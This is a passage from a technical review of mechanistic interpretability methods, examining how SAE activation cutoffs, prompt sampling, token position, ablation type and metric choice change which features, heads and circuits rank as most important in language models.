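Most of the improvement comes from selecting the active features again. A version that predicted changes for inactive features but kept the old cutoff had an error of 0.516 across the three TopK interventions, against 0.033 for the margin graph. The problem is minor for ReLU SAEs, because a ReLU feature switches on gradually from zero. A JumpReLU feature jumps when it crosses its threshold, so JumpReLU SAEs could have a similar problem, but Li didn't measure this.

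When Li removed all 16 active features at once, the margin graph's error was 0.670, slightly worse than the usual graph's 0.631. The margin graph was also slower than rerunning the layer exactly for 48 interventions, the number in a typical case, taking 10.3 milliseconds on a graphics processor compared with 2.9.

### Better feature predictions, worse output predictions

A graph that predicts the next layer's features better can predict the model's output worse. Li found this on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M by inserting each graph's predicted activations into the model at layer 4. Over 4,893 interventions, the average error in the logit difference was 0.285 for the margin graph and 0.146 for the usual graph. Predicting no change gave an error of 0.237, lower than the margin graph's.

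The example explains this result. The intervention changed one encoder score by only 0.2, so the model's activation may barely have moved. But the SAE now uses a different feature, and if the two features' directions are at right angles, its reconstruction has moved by about 4.2. The reconstruction error must have changed by nearly the opposite amount, because the reconstruction and the error still add up to the real activation. Li's test inserted the new features but kept the old error, so nothing cancelled the change in the reconstruction. In the public TopK pairs, the switching features typically produced a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the change in the model's own activation.

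A ranking by effect on the output can therefore be sound even if the edges between features are badly wrong, because subtracting a feature from the activation and running the model on the result doesn't involve the next SAE's selection. Rankings of features by their influence on other features are more vulnerable to errors in the edges, and so are the graph paths that explain how a top-ranked feature acts. The output test covers only one task and one pair of SAEs, so it is weak evidence against the margin graph in general.

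The same cutoff affects comparisons between dictionaries. Li trained SAEs on Pythia-70M from six seeds and asked how much of one seed's graph could be rebuilt from another's. The method writes each feature direction of one SAE as a combination of a few directions of the other and scores the result as

$$1 - \frac{\lVert A - \hat A\rVert^2}{\lVert A \rVert^2},$$

where $A$ is the original graph and $\hat A$ the rebuilt one. On the whole graph, combinations scored 0.57, and pairing each feature with at most one counterpart scored 0.22. Only 20% of the feature directions that the SAE writes to the activation could be represented by a single counterpart.

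For the part of the graph that involves active features, the score was 0.85 when Li used all of the other SAE's features and 0.47 when Li used only the active ones. Adding back the 10% of inactive features closest to the activation cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, while adding back a random 10% recovered 11%. Two SAEs can therefore encode much the same connections, yet a feature with a large score in one graph can be missing from the other because its encoder score was slightly below the cutoff.

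### Which methods find circuits best

*MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares methods by the circuits they produce across several models, tasks and kinds of ablation, and scores nodes as well as edges. It notes that exact patching becomes intractable as models grow, so it can't always be the reference. The benchmark instead tests whether the model still behaves normally when only the highest-ranked edges keep their original activations, and combines the results for circuits of different sizes.

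It has two main measures. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when the circuit preserves more of the model's performance. It selects edges by signed score, which favours edges that help the model, so a circuit can outperform the full model and the ratio can exceed 1. The circuit-model distance (CMD) selects edges by absolute score and measures how far the circuit departs from the full model, so lower is better.

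Zhang and Wang ran the benchmark on six combinations of model and task. They compared edge attribution patching (EAP) with EAP-IG, which averages gradients over blended prompts, and with their five-step correction, which they computed separately for each edge.

| Model and task | CPR: EAP | CPR: EAP-IG | CPR: five-step correction | CMD: EAP | CMD: EAP-IG | CMD: five-step correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
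| GPT-2 small, IOI | 1.19 | 1.83 | 2.24 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.025 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, IOI | 0.27 | 1.64 | 1.76 | 0.041 | 0.019 | 0.018 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.86 | 1.15 | 1.33 | 0.086 | 0.070 | 0.027 |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 1.28 | 3.29 | 2.15 | 0.045 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | 1.47 | 1.58 | 1.97 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.051 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ARC-Easy (science questions) | 1.43 | 1.60 | 1.94 | 0.037 | 0.043 | 0.017 |

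EAP-IG beat the single gradient on CPR in every setting, often by a wide margin. On CMD it was better for the two smaller models and worse for all three Gemma tasks. The five-step correction beat both methods on both measures in five of the six settings. In the sixth, IOI on Gemma, EAP-IG had the best CPR and the single gradient had the best CMD. Zhang and Wang ran these tests on their own method, and the settings don't include the benchmark's largest model.

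A method can also do well on circuits and badly on individual units. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) proposes GIM, which changes how gradients pass through attention, and evaluates it on the benchmark's circuit measures. When Zhang and Wang scored single heads with GIM, the error was larger than with plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks, and the top-5 overlap on factual completion in Llama-3.1-8B fell from 46% to 24%. They don't take this as evidence against GIM for circuits, since a circuit measure scores how well a set of edges works together, while exact patching ranks units one at a time. A high benchmark score is therefore a much weaker reason to trust a method's ranking of units than to trust the circuit it finds.

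## Does the order hold across prompts and token positions?

A unit's score for a whole task is an average over a set of prompts, and a different set would give a somewhat different average. A feature's score also depends on the token at which the researcher removes it. The ranking is therefore an estimate that may change when someone repeats the measurement, even with the same model and method.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, make this point about circuit discovery. What researchers want is a unit's average effect over all the prompts that could express a behaviour,

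$$\mu_u = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,x')\sim\mathcal{D}}\bigl[s_u(x, x')\bigr],$$

where $x'$ is the contrasting prompt. What they have is the mean over a finite sample, to which they apply a cutoff. A small error in the mean can move a unit across the cutoff.

### How much one edge's effect varies between prompts

Méloux and colleagues first measured exact effects by patching every edge in GPT-2 small on each IOI and Greater-Than prompt, which avoids the error of gradient approximations. They then divided the standard deviation of each edge's effect across prompts by the absolute value of its mean, a ratio called the coefficient of variation. It was often close to 0.5, so an edge with an average effect of 1 would typically have an effect between 0.5 and 1.5 on a single prompt.

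With edge attribution patching, the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean often exceeded 1. The estimated means and standard deviations were generally smaller than the exact ones, and the means shrank more. Méloux and colleagues conclude that gradient estimates add noise to effects that already vary, and that finding a stable circuit from a finite sample is "statistically precarious".

Averaging over prompts reduces this noise, but edges with similar mean effects can still end up in the wrong order. Suppose two edges have mean effects of 1.0 and 0.9, and their scores vary independently. By the formula given earlier for averages over models, which also works for prompts, an average over 100 prompts puts them in the wrong order about 7% of the time if the coefficient of variation is 0.5, and about 23% of the time if it is 1. If the second edge has a mean of 0.5 instead, the chance of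 a wrong order is negligible in both cases. An average over 100 prompts should therefore separate strong edges from weak ones but often misorder edges with similar effects. This calculation covers only random variation, not a gradient's systematic errors.

### Drawing the prompts again

To see how much this variation affects circuits, Méloux and colleagues reran the whole EAP-IG procedure on changed data. In one test, they made 100 bootstrap datasets by drawing prompts from the original with replacement, so some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. In other tests, they generated new datasets for the same task or paraphrased the prompts. They compared the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The index is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits that share no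 edges.

| Model and task | Resampled prompts | New datasets | Paraphrased prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, IOI | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Greater-Than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Greater-Than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| GPT-2 small, verb agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | not run |
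| Llama-3.2-1B, verb agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | not run |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, verb agreement | 0.69 | 0.77 | not run |
| Average | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

The averages in the last row cover different sets of tasks. Over the five combinations that all three tests share, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

Resampling the old prompts changed the circuits more than using new ones did, which is odd because a bootstrap is supposed to imitate a fresh sample of the same size. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to a shift in the prompts than to sampling noise. I think a difference in setup, such as the number of prompts in each dataset, is at least as likely an explanation. The quality of the circuits also differed greatly between the two tests. For IOI on Llama-3.2-1B, the circuit's answer differed from the model's on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap test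 and on 15% in the test with new datasets.

The high error rates also weaken the evidence. If a set of edges doesn't reproduce the behaviour, we learn little from its instability about whether the important edges are stable. GPT-2 small on IOI is a better test because its error was only 11%. Its Jaccard index of 0.67 means that two circuits of equal size share about 80% of their edges.

Many of the circuits were also tiny. The perfectly stable circuit for verb agreement in GPT-2 small had one edge. If two seven-edge circuits share five edges, their Jaccard index is only 5/9, or 0.56. Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose a minimum index of 0.8, under at least 100 bootstrap samples, for calling a circuit stable. Only the one-edge circuit meets that threshold in their results.

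### Changing the settings as well

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and compared seven versions of the procedure on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The versions differed in the gradient method, in whether they combined scores by sum or median, and in the values that replaced the original activations. For Greater-Than, one version found 28 edges and another found 10, and they shared three (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Their errors were still similar, at 19% and 20%. For verb agreement, the circuits from all seven versions had a Jaccard index of at least 0.53 with the most typical circuit.

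The selected edges also depended on the contrasting input. In a test on GPT-2 small that created this input by adding random noise to the token embeddings, the selection changed with the strength of the noise. The overlap between circuits was most erratic at an amplitude of about 0.2, within a tested range of 0.01 to 5.

In another experiment, Méloux and colleagues varied the data and the settings together for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small and collected 330 circuits. The results are more encouraging than their summary suggests. Only 464 of the model's edges (1.4%) appeared in any circuit. About half of these appeared in at least 10% of the circuits, and 94 appeared in at least 30%. The edge from MLP block 10 to the output appeared in 91.5%. The procedures therefore select different edges from a small set, but a few edges appear in almost every circuit. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that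 their measure treats all edges alike and could hide such a stable core.

### The same units from one example to the next

An average can be stable even if the individual examples have little in common. Li and Subramani looked at the examples themselves. For each of six tasks and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, they took 1,000 examples and scored every unit on each one. The tasks were addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object, and two sets of school science questions. The experiment had these steps:

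1. For each example $i$, keep the top 10% of units as that example's circuit $C_i$.
2. Collect the units that appear in at least half of these circuits. Call this the consensus circuit $S$.
3. Compute what share of a typical example's circuit belongs to the consensus:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

They did this once for components and once for MLP neurons, using both EAP-IG and RelP.

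| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit, compared with another task's | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

If the top 10% of units were chosen at random for each example, no unit would appear in half of the circuits and reuse would be zero. Reuse is above zero even for neurons. Under a stricter definition of consensus, which required a unit to appear in 85% of the circuits, reuse was practically zero for neurons but averaged 60.8% for components under EAP-IG.

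Components can have high reuse even if their order is unstable. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, so the top tenth has about 23 places, and 26 of the components are MLP blocks. Under EAP-IG, MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the circuits in the two Gemma models. If MLP blocks filled all 23 places and the order of the 26 blocks were random on every example, each block would still be in the top tenth 88% of the time, and reuse would be 100%.

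Neurons' average scores can be stable even when few of the same neurons matter across examples. A neuron that matters on one example in five can have a well-determined average over 1,000 examples, though that average describes few individual examples well. Li and Subramani found that removing the few consensus neurons often did considerable damage, even though most neurons on each example's list are outside the consensus.

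### Stable because every task needs them

A component may rank high on every example of a task because it ranks high on every task. Li and Subramani tested this by setting a task's consensus circuit to zero and measuring the loss of accuracy on that task, then repeating the measurement with the circuits of the other five tasks. Under EAP-IG, removing the task's own component circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's. For neurons the difference was 29.4 points. IOI was an exception, since removing its own neuron circuit did not change its accuracy.

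The component circuits of two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56 under EAP-IG. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. One of the heads mostly attended to the marker at the beginning of the text, which suggests a function unrelated to any particular task. Removing the components that belonged to only one task's circuit usually hurt the other tasks about as much as that task. Addition was the exception, losing 95% of its accuracy when its components were removed, while the other tasks lost 25%.

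The component ranking repeats well across examples, partly because it lists components that the model always uses, while the neuron ranking is specific to the task but repeats badly. In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani found that SAE feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent between examples. They tested features only in this model, and none of their tasks involves writing more than a short answer.

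### Two gradient methods on the same examples

The same experiment gives the most extensive comparison of EAP-IG with RelP. Within a single example, the two methods' component scores had a rank correlation of only 0.36 on average. Their consensus circuits for the same task had a Jaccard index of 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons. EAP-IG's component circuits for two unrelated tasks overlapped much more, with an index of 0.56.

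Both methods estimate the effect of the same kind of patch, so at least one must order the units differently from the true effects. Exact patching would have shown which one, but Li and Subramani didn't run it. Indirect evidence favours EAP-IG. In their tests, removing a circuit reduced accuracy more than removing a random set of the same size and mix of components, by an average of 56% of the original accuracy for EAP-IG and 11% for RelP. This control is weak for the Gemma models, though, because a circuit that contains nearly every MLP block leaves few blocks for the random set. The two methods also evaluate the gradient at different inputs, which may explain some of the disagreement.

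### The token at which a feature is measured

A head or an MLP block produces an output at every token. A feature is active at only some tokens, so researchers have to decide where to remove it. They usually choose the token where it is most active. Noël (2026) points out in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* that this choice depends on the dictionary, because each dictionary computes its own activations.

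Suppose the same feature appears in two dictionaries. Its activation is 5.0 at token A and 4.9 at token B in the first dictionary, and 4.8 at A and 5.0 at B in the second. In both dictionaries, removing the feature changes the model's predictions by 0.1 at A and by 0.6 at B. The usual practice is to score a feature at the token where its activation is highest, so this feature scores 0.1 in the first dictionary and 0.6 in the second. It therefore appears more important in the second dictionary, although removing it has the same effect at each token in both.

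Noël compared six released Gemma Scope dictionaries that cover the same layer of Gemma-2-2B but differ in width and sparsity, matching their features by the similarity of their directions. Depending on the pair of dictionaries, 30% to 48% of the matched features were most active at the same token. For nearly identical features, with a cosine similarity above 0.9, the share was only 60.2% in one pair and 52.3% in another.

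Released dictionaries differ in too many ways to show what causes a disagreement in scores. Noël therefore trained six TopK SAEs from the same random starting point, so that feature 100, say, began as the same direction in each. All six saw the same 12 million tokens and differed in one choice:

- One was the baseline.
- Two kept their feature directions close to the random starting values, with different degrees of strictness.
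- One had a learning rate ten times lower.
- One used 41 active features per token, compared with 82 in the others.
- One saw the training text in a different order.

The score was the KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions with and without the feature. On 384 sequences of text, two of the dictionaries agreed on the most active token for 13.9% of features in Gemma-2-2B, about four times the 3.5% expected by chance. Agreement fell from 18.1% with 96 sequences to 10.0% with 1,536, because each feature had more candidate tokens when there was more text.

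### A coefficient for whether the ranking would repeat

To measure how much the dictionaries disagree about importance, Noël uses generalizability theory, which psychologists developed to find out how much of a test score reflects the person and how much the test. It splits the variation in the scores into parts. Let $v_a$ be the variance between features and $v_{ab}$ the interaction, which is large if a feature matters more in one dictionary than in another relative to the other features. The rest, $v_e$, is the variance between the token positions at which a feature was measured. The generalizability coefficient is

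$$E\rho^2 = \frac{v_a}{v_a + v_{ab} + v_e/n}.$$

It is close to 1 if the features keep their order when the dictionary changes, and close to 0 if the differences between them are mostly noise. Noël describes $n$ as the number of dictionaries, but the formula doesn't divide $v_{ab}$ by $n$, so it better fits a ranking made with one dictionary and $n$ positions per feature. The result is the same here because there were six dictionaries and six positions per feature.

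An early run with 96 sequences shows how the formula works. Features accounted for 16.9% of the variance, the interaction for 12.5% and positions for 67.4%. The coefficient was therefore

$$\frac{0.169}{0.169 + 0.125 + 0.674/6} \approx 0.415 .$$

By the same figures, measuring each feature at only one position would reduce it to about 0.17. This is a strong reason to measure at several tokens, however one handles the choice of dictionary.

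Noël first concluded from this run that causal importance is not a property of the feature, but now withdraws that conclusion. The run measured each dictionary at its own preferred tokens, so the interaction mixed real disagreement between dictionaries about a feature with differences in position. Only 49 of the 5,436 combinations of feature and position were common to all six dictionaries, too few to separate the two causes, so Noël measured again.

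### The result at a shared token

In the new design, Noël scored each feature at the same tokens in all six dictionaries. These were the tokens where the feature's lowest activation across the six was largest, so no single dictionary determined the choice and the feature was active in all of them. The comparison uses the same features in both rows for each model, on 384 sequences.

| Model | Where each feature was measured | Share of variance from the interaction | Generalizability coefficient |
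| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B (93 features) | Each dictionary's own tokens | 7.6% | 0.738 |
| Gemma-2-2B (93 features) | Shared tokens | 0.0% | 0.869 |
| Gemma-3-1B (53 features) | Each dictionary's own tokens | 11.9% | 0.634 |
| Gemma-3-1B (53 features) | Shared tokens | 2.4% | 0.767 |

The 0.0% means that the interaction was too small to detect. Noël notes that the coefficient rises because the interaction in its denominator falls, so the two columns are one finding.

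When importance was measured at the same tokens in Gemma-2-2B, these 93 features ranked in much the same order across dictionaries trained with different learning rates, sparsity levels and training orders. This is good evidence that importance scores can be stable. Most of the apparent disagreement between dictionaries came from measuring importance at different tokens. When a ranking depends on the dictionary under the usual practice, measuring at the same tokens may therefore make it more stable without changing the model, the dictionaries or the kind of ablation.

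But the 93 features are a favourable sample. Noël started with 240 and kept those that were active in all six dictionaries at enough common tokens. On the full sample, with each dictionary measured at its own tokens, the interaction was 18.4%, more than twice the 7.6% in the table. Noël rightly argues that the selection makes the estimate of the problem conservative, because position matters more for the excluded features. But it also makes the ranking look more stable, because it removes the features most likely to change places.

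The rule for choosing shared tokens could also favour agreement, because it avoids tokens where one dictionary gives the feature a low activation. Noël defined failure in advance and then tested a rule that allowed more of these tokens. The interaction stayed at 0.0% for Gemma-2-2B. For Gemma-3-1B it was 6.3%, up from 2.4% under the original rule, and the gain in the coefficient could have been due to chance. The evidence from Gemma-3-1B is therefore much weaker.

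All six dictionaries also share a starting point, which keeps feature 100 from meaning something different in each but makes them more alike than dictionaries trained independently. Fixing the token makes measurements comparable between two dictionaries, but a feature's effect still varied greatly from one token to another. The feature's activation, the token's position in the text and its rank among the feature's tokens together explained just 0.5% of that variation. Noël suggests replacing the single number with a distribution over tokens or an average weighted by activation, but hasn't tested which is more stable.

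### What to report with a score

Noël reviewed five papers that remove single features and measure the size of the effect. Four gave no position in the sections reviewed, and the fifth used one hand-picked token. This doesn't mean that the researchers chose badly, only that readers can't tell what they did. The paper asks researchers to report four things:

- the token positions and how many of them they measured per feature;
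- the effect divided by the size of the change to the activation, because removing a strongly active feature is a larger intervention;
- statistics that exclude special tokens, such as the marker at the start of a text;
- the range of results across different ways of training the dictionary.

Dividing effects by the size of the change, or including special tokens, can reverse a result. Noël compared the rarest tenth of a dictionary's features with equally rare features from an untrained random dictionary. The trained features had less raw effect than the random ones (a ratio of 0.683), but more effect after division by the size of the change (1.687). Special tokens affected how well a released dictionary reconstructed the activations: its explained variance was 0.863 without the first position and −3.5 with it.

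Results can also depend on the amount of text. Noël withdrew five claims during the project, and several effects that were statistically significant on 96 sequences disappeared on 384.

### Features that switch off when the text is reworded

A feature also scores zero wherever it is inactive. This matters because some features fail to activate on texts that look just like the ones that activate them.

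Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often a feature activates on text similar to passages that already activate it. For each feature, they collected 15 passages that activate it and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. They sampled 10,000 features from a Gemma Scope dictionary of about a million features, and 2,061 remained after they removed rare features and those that didn't respond reliably to shortened passages.

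Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, only 82 (6%) were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. To check whether the passages themselves caused the failures, Tian and colleagues showed human judges some that had failed to activate the feature, mixed with real examples. The judges rated 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from passages that activate the feature, compared with 83% of the real examples. So most of the failures are genuine, though selecting for high interpretability scores had already excluded many features that might have done worse.

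Paraphrases are a stricter test, since the meaning should stay the same. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 and measured how often a feature that is active on a text remains active on its paraphrase. Common features, active on at least half of inputs, almost always remained active. Rare features, active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, remained active in 65.0% of cases with a dictionary of 3,072 features and in 58.5% with one of 12,288.

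The larger dictionary also kept more features active at once, and this turned out to cause the lower sensitivity. Huang and colleagues trained dictionaries with every combination of three widths and three values of the TopK cutoff $k$. Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 lowered the average sensitivity of rare features from 0.645 to 0.497, while sensitivity differed by at most 0.019 between widths. The larger $k$ also improved reconstruction, the usual measure of quality, even though it made the features less reliable.

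The cutoff that caused errors in attribution graphs also helps explain this, because a larger $k$ leaves more features with scores close to it. Paraphrasing removed 94.1% of the active features closest to the cutoff, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. One feature fell from 128th place, the last one kept, to 155th on a paraphrase that preserved the sentence's content.

These losses can change a ranking. Suppose a rare feature has an effect of 0.5 when active and a common one has an effect of 0.4, so the rare feature ranks higher on the original texts. If the rare feature remains active on 58.5% of the paraphrases and the common one on 95.6%, as in the larger dictionary, their average effects on the paraphrases are 0.29 and 0.38, which reverses the order. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Tian and colleagues measured importance scores, so how often this happens in real rankings is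 unknown. The figures for GPT-2 may also differ for single tokens, because Huang and colleagues averaged each text's activations into one vector before testing the features.

Attention heads and MLP blocks can't switch off in this way, which may be one reason the edges found by Méloux and colleagues held up fairly well under paraphrasing. TopK features can be made more stable by a change in training. Huang and colleagues added a penalty that keeps features that are active on a text ranked above their closest competitors on its paraphrase. On texts not used to design the method, this raised the sensitivity of rare features from 0.467 to 0.555 with almost no loss in reconstruction. The gain was much smaller in a Qwen model, from 0.929 to 0.946, and there was none in Gemma-2-9B, where fewer inputs had features crowded around the cutoff.

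## Does the order depend on the kind of ablation, metric or score?

Researchers who score units have to choose what replaces an activation, which metric to use and sometimes whether to intervene at all. Two careful researchers can make different choices for the same model and rank different units highest, either because one of them made a mistake or because they measured different things.

### When one ranking is simply wrong

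*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes a clear mistake. An attention block joins the outputs of its heads into one long vector and multiplies it by a matrix, which mixes them. To remove one head, one has to set its part of the vector to zero before the multiplication, but it is easy to write code that does so afterwards. With two heads whose outputs are the numbers $z_1$ and $z_2$, the block's output is

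$$(W_{11}z_1 + W_{12}z_2,\;\; W_{21}z_1 + W_{22}z_2).$$

Setting the first coordinate to zero removes part of both heads and leaves $W_{21}z_1$ in place. On a copying task, the scores from the two versions of the code had a correlation of 0.057, and their top five heads did not overlap. The correct version gave a stable order, with a rank correlation of 0.974 across all 144 heads between the discovery prompts and held-out prompts. A paper could call either version "zero ablation", so readers would have to check the code.

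### How the prompt is corrupted

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares two ways of corrupting a prompt before restoring one activation at a time. One adds noise to the key tokens, as in causal tracing. The other, token replacement, replaces those tokens with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum".

One study of factual recall in GPT-2 XL corrupted the prompt with either noise or token replacement, then restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. With noise, the effect of restoring layers had a clear peak around layer 16. With token replacement, the peak was hardly visible. When the study varied the number of layers restored together, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement. But on some arithmetic tasks in another model, token replacement gave the sharper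 peak.

On IOI in GPT-2 small, they counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average head's. With the probability of the correct name as the metric, each method detected six of the 13 heads in the main classes of the known circuit, but not the same six:

| Class of head | Heads in the class | Detected with token replacement | Detected with noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
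| Name movers, which copy the correct name | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Negative name movers, which work against it | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| S-inhibition heads, which steer name movers away from the repeated name | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Duplicate token heads, which notice the repetition | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Induction heads, which continue repeated patterns | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Noise seems to disrupt the model in ways beyond removing the name. On normal prompts, the name movers gave 58% of their attention to the correct name, but under noise they gave the two names 26% and 21%. Restoring the S-inhibition heads brought back the model's full preference for the correct name after token replacement, but only about half of it after noise. Noise therefore measures which units can repair a model in an unusual state, while token replacement measures which units carry the difference between two normal prompts. Most researchers want to know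 the second. Consistent with this, Li and Janson later found that causal tracing gave a sharper picture with a trained constant than with noise.

The results also depend on which token is damaged. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the three name movers when they damaged the second mention of the repeated name, but almost every technique found all three when they damaged the first mention and the other name. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that each combination of method and metric detects a different incomplete subset of the IOI heads.

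### Which number to read from the output

One of the negative name movers, head 10 of layer 11, shows how a metric can hide a unit. After token replacement, the model gave the correct name an average probability of 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. The average head's effect was 0.003, with a standard deviation of 0.015, so the threshold for detection was

$$0.003 - 2 \times 0.015 = -0.027 .$$

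When the metric is probability, a harmful head can score low enough to be detected only by bringing the probability almost to zero. One such head scored −0.022 and was missed. The logit difference has no lower limit, and it detected the head.

The metric can also reverse a ranking. Zhang and Nanda summed the MLP layers' effects at the subject's last token and at its middle tokens. Under noise, the last token's total was 1.74 times the middle tokens' total when measured by probability, but only 0.77 times when measured by logit difference. The conclusion that the model recalls a fact mainly at the last subject token therefore depends on the metric.

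Unlike the logit difference, probability isn't linear in the logits. If only two answers are possible, a unit that adds 2 to the logit difference raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.12 when the difference starts at −4, and from 0.27 to 0.73 when it starts at −1. Measured by probability, the unit's effect is more than four times as large in the second case. A head that raises the logits of all names equally doesn't change the logit difference, but it can change the probability. Including such a head is reasonable if one wants to know why the model predicts a name at all. The KL divergence measures any change in the predictions, including those for words unrelated to the task.

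More recent comparisons suggest that the metric matters less under mild interventions. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) scored a fixed circuit with three measures of error while swapping activations at random. At swap probabilities of 0.2 or less, all three gave a fidelity between 0.94 and 0.99 and were statistically indistinguishable. At 0.5, one gave 0.674 and another 0.578. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that using KL divergence did not change its conclusions, but that the measure becomes infinite when a probability rounds to zero, as it did in Pythia-160M. Neither comparison tests whether individual heads keep their rank.

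### The ablation used to test a circuit

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed that a circuit's faithfulness score also depends on how one tests it. They listed six choices a tester has to make and found that no two of seven earlier studies had used the same combination.

They retested the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues had worked out by hand. In the original test, the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. That test used mean ablation on every node outside the circuit. Changing one choice at a time had these effects:

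- Ablating edges instead of nodes gave much higher scores. With the circuit's own token positions, the median was well above 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than the whole model did.
- Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, clearly so for nodes but not for edges.
- Ignoring the token positions that belong to the circuit lowered the scores.
- Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave much higher scores than dividing the average logit differences.

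The averaging method alone can change whether a circuit scores below or above the full model. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the full model's gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 138%.

Miller and colleagues argue that no single score is the true one, using a tiny transformer with known weights as an example. For each token, the model outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Resample ablation replaces these positions with identical ones, so the edge scores zero and belongs at the bottom of the ranking. Zero ablation deletes them and the model fails, so by that measure the edge belongs in the circuit. Conmy and colleagues had counted the edge as part of the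 correct circuit and concluded that three search methods based on resample ablation were imperfect. When Miller and colleagues removed the edge from the correct circuit and had all three methods score edges, every method recovered the circuit perfectly.

For the indirect object identification (IOI) task, they recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever makes the model predict a name at all, and mean ablation if it should include only what makes the model pick the right name.

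### Varying seven choices together

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, used Miller and colleagues' software to search for IOI circuits in GPT-2 small while varying seven choices at once, including the metric, the ablation and the search method. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed rule summarised each circuit by its main layers (early, middle or late) and its size. Two combinations drawn at random gave different summaries 73.2% of the time. The most common summary, a large circuit in early layers, described 41.1% of the circuits, and the next most common, a small circuit in late layers, described 28.5%.

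Part of this disagreement comes from size alone. About 60% of the circuits had either 10 or 10,000 edges, and a 10-edge circuit and a 10,000-edge circuit can share at most 0.1% of their combined edges. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, and only in the main layers, the disagreement fell to 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The real circuits agree more than chance, but not by much. The study also covers a single model and task, and its rule for choosing the size of a circuit discarded half of the combinations, far more for some metrics than for others.

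### Zero and mean ablation of the heads behind one feature

The choice between zero and mean ablation also matters when researchers look for the heads that drive a learned feature. An independent researcher trained a TopK SAE on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and chose the feature that responded most strongly to induction prompts, in which a pair of tokens A B appears, A appears again and the model should predict B. The researcher then ablated each head of that layer in turn and recorded the change in the feature's activation:

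| Head | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0 | +14% |

Head 3 ranks as the main driver of the feature under zero ablation. Under mean ablation, none of these heads drives the feature, and the largest change is an increase from removing head 2. The researcher attributes the difference to zero ablation giving later computations an input that the model never saw in training.

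Another possible explanation is that head 3 does activate the feature, but mean ablation doesn't remove the signal responsible. The average came from the same induction prompts, all of which contain a repeated token. If head 3 adds much the same "repeated token" signal on every prompt, mean ablation leaves that signal in place. Averaging over prompts without a repeated token would test this.

The result covers one feature in one layer of one model, and the researcher did not try resample ablation. For a different feature, removing head 6 lowered the activation by about 30% under both kinds of ablation. The two also agreed closely in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), where removing five heads that matter for maths word problems in Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation. Both ablations used the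 same five heads, so the test doesn't show whether mean ablation would have selected them. In *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), the researchers preferred zero ablation because the versions of mean ablation they tried often barely distinguished one group of heads from another.

### Direct contribution and patching in reward models

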